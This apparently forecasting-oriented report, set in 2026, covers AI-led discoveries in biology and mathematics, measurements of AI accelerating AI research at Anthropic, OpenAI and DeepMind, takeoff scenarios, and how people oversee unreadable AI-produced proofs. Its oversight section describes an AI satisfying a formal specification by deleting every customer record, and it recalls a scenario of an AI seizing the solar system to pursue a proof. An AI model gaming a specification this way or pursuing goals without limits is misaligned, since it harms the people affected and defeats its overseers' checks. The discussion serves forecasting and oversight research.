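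Protein structure prediction resembles mathematics more than medicine because the slow experiments had already been done. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured and deposited in a public database since 1971, and CASP supplied hidden answers to test it on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the clearest breakthroughs are in fields that already had good data, including structural biology and materials science. As a rough guide for forecasters, if the measurements needed to check an answer already exist, the time to a solution may depend mostly on the AI.

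Weather forecasting also fits. The AI system Aardvark Weather replaced the entire conventional process of computing a forecast, and anyone can check a five-day forecast after five days.

### Recent results and how researchers confirmed them

The AI result closest to fundamental physics in 2026 was OpenAI's Yang–Mills construction, but that is mathematics and needed no measurement. Most of the results that needed experiments came from biology.

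José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. They found that the resistance genes travel in particles that take tails from viruses and use them to enter new species of bacteria. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés described the problem to the company's AI agent Co-Scientist in 2024, before the team had published its answer. Within two days the agent returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first was the team's own.

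That is strong evidence that an AI system can find a good idea quickly, but weaker evidence about how long a solution takes, because the team had already spent years on the experiments that confirmed the idea. Starting with the right hypothesis would have saved Penadés some wrong turns, but he would still have had to do the decisive experiments.

Nobody knew which existing drugs might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, when Gary Peltz of Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for candidates. He chose two drugs himself and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regrowth. The comparison is too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If the five drugs had been divided at random, both effective ones would have landed in the group of three 30 percent of the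 time.

A similar system, Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A commenter on Blekhman's post points out that the laboratory ran the test with a standard cell line and beads instead of the fresh eye cells and natural material Robin had proposed, because the substitutes were quicker to get.

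Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring of the lungs), has gone further. It comes from Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI. *The world this wiki*, an online digest, reports that Insilico took 18 months to get from the idea to a compound ready for development, compared with the usual four and a half years, and that the drug has succeeded in mid-stage trials. If the remaining steps take the usual ten years, saving three years shortens the whole process by 21 percent.

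| Result | Strongest test described | What a treatment would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Superbugs (Co-Scientist) | The team's own earlier experiments | Not a treatment |
| Liver fibrosis (Co-Scientist) | Human liver cells in the laboratory | All stages of patient trials for this use |
| Macular degeneration (Robin) | Cells in the laboratory | All stages of patient trials for this use |
| Lung fibrosis (Insilico) | Mid-stage trials in patients | A large trial and approval |

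None of these is as famous or as definitive as the Riemann hypothesis. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, concludes that AI has not advanced drug discovery or experimental biology as quickly as it has advanced mathematics.

### What forecasters expect for drugs

In the survey round that included the Millennium question, LEAP asked its panel what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered by AI. The median expert predicted 1.6 percent in 2027, 5 percent in 2030 and 25 percent in 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts predicted 10 percent or less, and another quarter predicted 50 percent or more.

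Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers for the first two dates, but for 2040 superforecasters expected 45 percent and the public 15 percent. This is unusual, because superforecasters are no more optimistic than experts on most of the panel's questions. Superforecasters as a group also saw a 25 percent chance that AI-discovered drugs would account for more than 70 percent of sales by 2040.

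Those with low forecasts mostly cited the time drug development takes. One expert wrote that a drug typically takes more than ten years to get through US approval and that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have entered Phase III, the large final trials. Those with high forecasts pointed out that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in Phase I, which mainly tests safety. Others replied that the early ones had then done no better than average in Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works. If that holds, AI has so far improved results at the stage where drugs are least likely to fail because the idea behind them was wrong.

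Panelists disagreed about which drugs the question covers. Some would count any drug that involved machine learning, while others doubted that older statistical methods should qualify. Drug sales are very uneven, so a single AI-discovered blockbuster could raise the figure more than a dozen drugs for rare diseases would.

The panel was too cautious about mathematics, but that doesn't justify raising its drug forecasts by a similar amount. OpenAI settled Navier–Stokes eight days after it began training the model. A drug that reaches pharmacies in 2029 is almost certainly in trials already, and a forecaster can look it up. Slow testing makes the near future of medicine easier to predict than that of mathematics. The forecast for 2040 is much less certain, because AI could still choose most of the compounds companies sell by then.

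### More ideas than laboratories can test

If ideas become easier to produce but not easier to test, untested ideas should pile up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, alongside 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models.

In the survey, 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) adds that 24 percent named physical experiments and data collection as their biggest constraint, the most common answer. In the physical sciences and engineering, 30 percent did.

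The scientists who used AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average but had to spend part of that time checking its output. Of those who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of it checking, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the share was highest in health and the life sciences, where checking a prediction can mean running the experiment.

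These are scientists' own impressions, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The study also did not measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. The figures are evidence that testing is becoming the bottleneck, but not that discovery has stalled.

The effect of a growing backlog depends on how a group chooses which ideas to test. DeepTech gives the example of a group that used to have ten good ideas a month and could test eight. With AI, it has 100 ideas a month and can test ten. If the ideas are as good as before and the group picks at random, it makes 25 percent more discoveries. If AI can rank the 100 ideas so that the top ten are twice as likely to work, the group makes two and a half times as many discoveries as it did before AI.

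Nobody has shown that AI rankings are that good. The reader of Blekhman's post suggests a cheap test, which is to include two or three low-ranked candidates in each round of experiments and compare their success rate with that of the high-ranked ones. Several laboratories could do this within a year, and forecasters would learn more from the result than from another survey.

AI also risks drawing scientists towards questions with quick answers. Nearly half of the respondents said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, although most also said it had broadened their research. If laboratories choose more of these safer projects, they could solve more questions while the famous ones stay open.

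### Can simulations and automated laboratories shorten the tests?

Optimists reply that testing will speed up too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup requires that the steps AI cannot accelerate take up less than a tenth of the time today. Trials and approval alone take up about two thirds of the time needed to develop a drug. Amodei's prediction therefore requires shorter trials, or far fewer failed ones.

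Some of this is under way. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Researchers specify what a protein should do, AI designs candidates, and machines make and test them. The plan is to produce and measure more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or over 200 a day. Google DeepMind has a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and Anthropic has set up its own near San Francisco. AI companies are probably investing in laboratories because they don't think reasoning alone is enough.

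The startup Capable says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman found that only one of the company's six modules designs drugs. Much of the time saved came from an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. This counts against the idea that AI alone speeds up science, but it also shows that an organisation can remove some delays that seem unavoidable.

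Automation works best for simple, repeatable procedures. James Zou of Stanford, who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automated laboratories can mostly do some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Cells also need time to grow, and some mice have to age before they show a disease. A trial to test whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign, such as a blood test result.

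Simulation could replace some experiments, and some of LEAP's more optimistic panelists expect simulated drug responses to simplify trials. But a simulation is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. AlphaFold was trained on 170,000 measured protein structures, and there is no comparable record of how new drugs affect the whole human body.

The more immediate gains may come from using existing data better. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare a hypothesis with past experiments on a scale no person could manage, and so improve the design of the next experiment. In cosmology, it could test large families of theories against existing telescope observations. In medicine, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could search health records for patients suited to trials, which would shorten recruitment without changing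 the trials themselves.

Other delays are institutional. Blekhman puts the wait for a research grant at 12 to 18 months, with months more for ethics approvals and agreements between universities. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) likewise lists trust and institutional authority among the constraints that remain once reasoning is abundant. Governments and universities could shorten these waits without better AI, but they have had reasons to do so for decades and the waits are still long.

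A forecaster can also use the steps from the Hodge example for an empirical question, but the second step changes. The forecaster lists the measurements that would settle the question, finds out whether the data or the instrument already exists, and subtracts the total time needed for the remaining tests instead of three months for checking. For a new treatment with a deadline at the end of 2028, this often leaves no time, so the forecast should be close to zero however good the AI is, unless the treatment is already in late trials.

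## What do solved problems say about a takeoff in AI progress?

AI research needs no patients or animals, and most of its experiments are training runs and tests on computers, so better reasoning could shorten it far more than it shortens drug development. If AI systems do this research well, each new model could help build the next one sooner, and progress could speed up into a takeoff. Several people who worry about a takeoff took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning that one is close.

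### The warning

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Developers can train a model by using Lean to check its proofs. In AI research, a program can measure whether a change makes a model train faster or score higher, so the same kind of training should work there. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That is well below weapons grade, but the same process might enrich it further.

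The Riemann hypothesis had long appeared in discussions of dangerous AI. Williams recalls a scenario in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware for the task. The idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, according to LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*. That scenario is about an AI that pursues a harmless goal without limits, and it does not imply that a proof would be a sign of danger. Andrew Sutherland came closer to Yudkowsky's argument in 2024, when he said that if an AI proved the hypothesis, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems".

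Häggström, a mathematician, thinks mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research. He points out that AI also improved enormously at software engineering and computer security over the same 12 months, and he thinks it could within months be good enough to start improving itself.

One objection to this conclusion is that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people had thought. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom Häggström quotes, grants this but replies that much more efficient AI algorithms may also be "easier than expected" to find. His reply is a good reason not to feel safe, but it isn't evidence that such algorithms are within reach.

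### Does skill at proofs carry over?

Williams also gives the opposing view, that the intelligence needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. AI models might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, because no program can check a wedding plan and the couple may not know what they want until they see it. AI research includes some work that a computer can check, such as making a program faster, and some that nobody can check in advance, such as deciding which of 50 ideas should get a month of computing.

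A model's abilities can differ slightly even between mathematics and programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* calculates separate versions for the two skills. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps suggest that a company's lead in mathematics need not carry over to software, but they are too small to suggest that a model could be brilliant at proofs and useless at programming.

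Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that fast AI research is near but disputes that this makes disaster more likely. He argues that AI reached superhuman research ability before it could act independently in the wider world, so people can still use it for research on AI safety. A commenter replies that this is reassuring only if making AI safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, and that it may be much harder. They disagree about how a takeoff would end, which doesn't settle when one would happen.

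### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

A more direct test is to measure whether AI progress has sped up. Staff of METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates.

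| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different factors are additive, AI would supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check this split. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

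Progress has also accelerated this much before, for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies started building reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Few people would attribute that change to AI doing AI research. METR likewise thinks other factors contributed to the start of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, although METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

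The limit to "well-specified tasks" matters too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI similarly cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much in the acceleration of 2024.

The result still surprised well-informed people, much as the proofs did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

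METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The visit ended on 29 October, and Claude and Levent Alpöge had their proof of the Riemann hypothesis 18 days later. Helping to prove it does not seem to require the ability to run AI research alone.

### What happened at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

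OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

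This pattern fits poorly with the simplest version of Yudkowsky's claim. A computer can easily test whether inference code works and how fast it runs, yet the agents were bad at writing it. Easy testing may be necessary for quick progress, but this evidence suggests it isn't enough.

A success rate of 46 percent also saves less time than it seems, because someone has to check the work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. The researcher always spends the half hour checking and still has to do the task 54 percent of the time, for an average of 2.1 hours. That makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast. With a success rate of 79 percent, the researcher would be 2.7 times as fast, and with 25 percent, only 1.1 times.

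OpenAI's agents needed more help with longer tasks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and more investment in its organisation.

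However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, because the company released several models in between and because even steady progress might have slowed without AI's help. But the October finding deserves more weight until the company updates it, since it was a measurement and Kavukcuoglu was giving an opinion.

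### Work without a clear answer

Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average.

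A month later Epoch AI tested six models, including newer ones, and none met its standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent. Models can score this high and still fail every task, because work that meets most of the criteria can have a flaw that makes it unusable. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings, which are serious weaknesses in a researcher.

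This is the best support for the view that skill at proofs doesn't carry over to vaguer work, but it is limited because the tasks come from one small organisation and one model improved by 17 points from one version to the next. The test also casts some doubt on METR's estimate. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch index but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. METR's main estimate relies on a similar index, so a doubling there may correspond to a larger or smaller change in research quality.

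### The feedback loop and its limits

A better model writes code and runs experiments faster, so the company finds improvements sooner and uses them to train an even better model. Whether each round is shorter than the last depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In this invented example, the first new model takes 12 months, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did.

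| Research needed for each new model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |

In the first row, any number of further models would fit into three years. Training and testing a model take some minimum time, so this could not happen, but progress could become very fast before it reached that limit. In the second row, AI contributes more every year and the pace of progress stays the same, which would be consistent with Google DeepMind's steady index.

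The public can't tell which row describes Anthropic. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

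Cotra also calculates how much faster the researchers must be working. Models improve through more training compute and through better software. If the two used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, software must advance three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must advance 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

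Better software requires both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing grows as before, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because the easy improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which supports her estimate only weakly. METR (2026) had warned in May that such surveys provide little evidence, partly because people judge their own speed badly.

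Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more computing, because otherwise their ideas wait in a queue. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is labour, human or AI, and C is the computing available for experiments. For software to advance 2.5 times as fast with C on its old path, L must rise 5.3 times. If C also rises 2.5 times, then L needs to rise only 2.5 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80 percent. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the matter, since the computing that Tadepalli has in mind is for testing ideas.

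This dispute is partly about wording. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the purchase. But the difference between adding computing power and improving software matters for a forecast, because chips and data centres take time to build. A feedback loop that needs more of them in every round will run more slowly than one that needs only better software.

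Judgment is another limit. Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses what an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implies about its research. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each project still needs just as much of that work, then even infinitely fast coding can only double their output. An eightfold increase therefore means either that AI also speeds up the other work or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. The other work includes deciding what to test and what a result means, which the models did poorly in Epoch AI's test.

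### Do the new theorems speed up AI research?

The solution to 3SUM, one of the solved problems, is a faster algorithm, but the gain is too small to make computers noticeably more useful. Even with no overhead, the new method would halve the number of steps only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe.

Matrix multiplication matters far more, because it makes up most of the work of training and running a language model. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 10¹² steps with the ordinary method, while OpenAI's exponent of 9/4 suggests about 10⁹. A thousandfold reduction would transform AI, but the exponent leaves out the overhead. Computer scientists have had methods with an exponent below 2.4 since about 1990, but companies don't train models with them because the overhead makes them slower than the ordinary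 method at any practical size. OpenAI's theorem will speed up training only if it leads to a method with far less overhead.

The theorems AI has proved have so far contributed almost nothing to the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, though the techniques used to prove them may contribute more. A company that has learned to coordinate 10,000 agents on a proof can try the same approach on its own software, but each test there may need a training run instead of a few minutes of checking in Lean.

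### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has written rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, for handling the risks of more capable models. As Cotra summarises the version of July 2026, it sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", with two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
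- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report. There, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The gap of 0.03 between that figure and two is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "about two" would have been a fairer description than "less than two".

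METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra replied that Anthropic appeared to have met it already.

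On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing. It said it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because expecting the acceleration is enough. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast by people who can see unreleased models, and it does not confirm that research had already doubled in speed. Anthropic also could not have relied on the Riemann proof, which was finished six days later.

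### How far should a solved conjecture move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gives a takeoff within three years a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. When new evidence arrives, the forecaster multiplies the odds by how many times as likely it is if a takeoff is coming than if it isn't. The multipliers in this table are judgements, and other people will choose different ones.

| Evidence | Multiplier | New probability |
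|---|---|---|
| The Riemann proof, for someone who had ignored all earlier AI news | 2 | 33% |
| The same proof, for someone who had followed the autumn's results | 1.2 | 23% |
| METR's estimate, with most of the key evidence redacted | 2.5 | 38% |
| A fully documented doubling of research speed, mainly due to AI | 4 | 50% |

The proof gets a modest multiplier because AI could well have found it in a world with no takeoff. Mathematics needs no experiments, and a computer can easily check each proof, so AI could master it while AI research was still slowed by the wait for chips and for people to decide what to try. Inferring a takeoff from the proof requires assuming that the skill carries over to AI research, that it speeds up the whole research process, and that improvements don't become harder to find as fast as the research speeds up.

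Measuring research speed makes the first two assumptions unnecessary. AI progress should begin to speed up before a takeoff is complete, and anyone with access to a company's data can look for that. The third assumption remains, so even a perfect measurement of one doubling would leave a lot of doubt.

Forecasters should not apply all of these multipliers in turn, because better models probably caused both the proof and the faster research. Someone who has already taken METR's estimate into account should revise their forecast only a little further for the proof. People who expected the Riemann hypothesis to last until 2050 should revise more than people who expected a proof by 2029, because their surprise shows that they had misjudged what AI can do.

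The same reasoning applies to signs of a slowdown. A few months without a famous theorem would be weak evidence against a takeoff, since the companies might have run out of easier problems or turned to other work. But if Anthropic's index fell back to its earlier rate while AI wrote more and more of the company's code, a forecaster should lower their probability of a takeoff considerably, even if AI settled the Hodge conjecture that month.

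## What follows for the oversight of AI?

People overseeing an AI system have to judge its work and correct it where necessary, and they usually judge work by following it. Hardly anyone can follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Independent checkers accepted the Lean code, but the version for human readers that Levent Alpöge got from Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. TechSpot quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty". A specialist reading 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish it.

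### What a formal check can tell an overseer

Tao points out that the correctness of a formally verified proof doesn't depend on its author's reputation or diligence. It doesn't depend on the author's honesty either, which matters when the author is an AI system whose goals nobody can inspect. A checking program needs no mathematical insight, so people can use it to verify work from a system far more capable than they are. Few other methods of oversight allow this, since an auditor or referee normally has to know about as much as the person whose work they examine.

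A formal proof gives certainty only about the claim as stated. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that deletes customer records more than seven years old, together with a Lean proof that no such record remains. A program that deletes every record would meet that condition. The company can add that the program must keep newer records, but it also has to think of backups, records needed for a lawsuit and anything else the program might touch. Mathematicians have had 167 years to agree on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, whereas most overseers would have to write their statement from scratch.

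They may also ask for the wrong thing. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, and that when non-mathematicians pose a mathematical question, it is unlikely to be the one that would help them most. Programmers call shortcuts that make later work harder "technical debt". If Cohn is right, results that nobody understands are a debt of this kind, because people who don't understand the last answer will write a worse specification for the next one.

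In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives experts ideas they can grasp and reuse. Proofs used to meet both notions because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without understanding its main ideas. With AI, a proof can meet the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution, a stricter view than that of Charles Fefferman, who regarded the problem as solved.

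They also describe the opposite failure, an argument that conveys a grand idea without establishing that the result is true. Overseers run this risk when they rely on an AI system's explanation of its own work. Tao warns that AI prose can be too slick, making hard steps look as easy as routine ones, so readers don't know where to slow down. Lean can check the proof but not whether an English explanation matches it.

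Much other work has no formal statement to check. Nobody can state in Lean that a research plan is sensible or that a chatbot answered honestly, because the terms have no agreed definitions. This limits how far people can expect to hand AI safety research to AI systems and verify the results. Proof checkers can verify the part of that research that consists of theorems, but not whether a safety method will work on a real system.

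Unreadable proofs may be a temporary problem. Anthropic's staff soon produced a far shorter version of the Riemann code, and Cohn notes that mathematicians' own work often goes through a messy stage too. *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) is less hopeful. It reports that AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas, and Sahai expects all mathematicians to learn what it feels like to fall behind. Both views could be right, because explanations can improve while results still arrive faster than anyone can study them.

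### How mathematicians responded

Mathematicians have had to review a lot of AI work at short notice, and their new rules are an early test of how people might do this. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, whose 23 recommendations include that authors disclose their use of AI and that credit and responsibility go only to people.

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a sharper declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians value a solution for the understanding it brings. In AI safety, misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The medallists mean a conflict between companies and a profession, but the mechanism is similar.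 Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, but became less reliable once companies began to optimise for solving them.

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody could explain it, even if a computer had verified it. Applied strictly, the rule would have kept the Riemann proof private, since Alpöge is still absorbing the mathematics behind it. Outsiders could check and study the proof only because he released the code. Journals could adopt the rule without preventing such checks if authors remained free to post their code elsewhere.

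STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a similar test for its 2027 edition. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions. In November the public list for 2027 showed 1,665, so the limit did not prevent a large increase. A video is a weaker test than live questions, because an author can read out an explanation that a chatbot wrote.

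Other proposals would reward people for making proofs understandable. Cohn observes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry took up the same idea at a two-day meeting. The meeting's report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends that departments count turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as a contribution. It treats formal proof as a supplement to existing practice and holds authors responsible for their claims regardless of what a computer has checked.

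The summit's participants also suggest that departments let job applicants leave out their future research plans. This may be a response to the fear that Auffinger describes. Some of his colleagues say they will no longer post papers on the main preprint server, and trainees have rushed papers online because others could quickly carry out the strategies they had outlined. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's worry that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. If mathematicians stop sharing unfinished work, forecasters will lose one of their few public sources of early evidence.

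*The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) found the community's responses generally positive and encouraging, but it appeared on 5 October, the day before OpenAI released 722 papers. Among the reactions that Proofs and Prompts then collected, Henry Wilton's was much darker. He compared the release to a tsunami and accused OpenAI of sweeping away the community's structures for its own financial gain.

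### Open problems that protect people

Some open problems are useful because nobody can solve them. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but if the primes are large enough, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this difficulty. A large quantum computer could recover the primes, so the US standards agency NIST has adopted post-quantum standards that depend on other problems. Several of these problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Structured lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes the encryption more efficient, but attackers might be able to exploit it.

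An internal Claude model found new results about lattices, including a quantum attack on some structured ones. Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack does not threaten NIST's current standards. The attack would need vastly more computation to break them than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but still recommends moving to these standards because a quantum computer could break the older encryption far more easily. It also advises organisations to design systems so that they can replace any one method quickly.

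On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed a second set of discoveries, which affects encryption in use today. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It was not clear at the time whether the warning was about Anthropic's lattice results.

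In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government had known for months. Private talks had been under way since the summer, and at least three companies, including Google, took part. The companies have not broken the encryption, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies did. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted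 any further work limited to a small team that coordinates with it.

The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not announce a pause. They also said they would not publish their methods or reveal exactly when they made the discoveries. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

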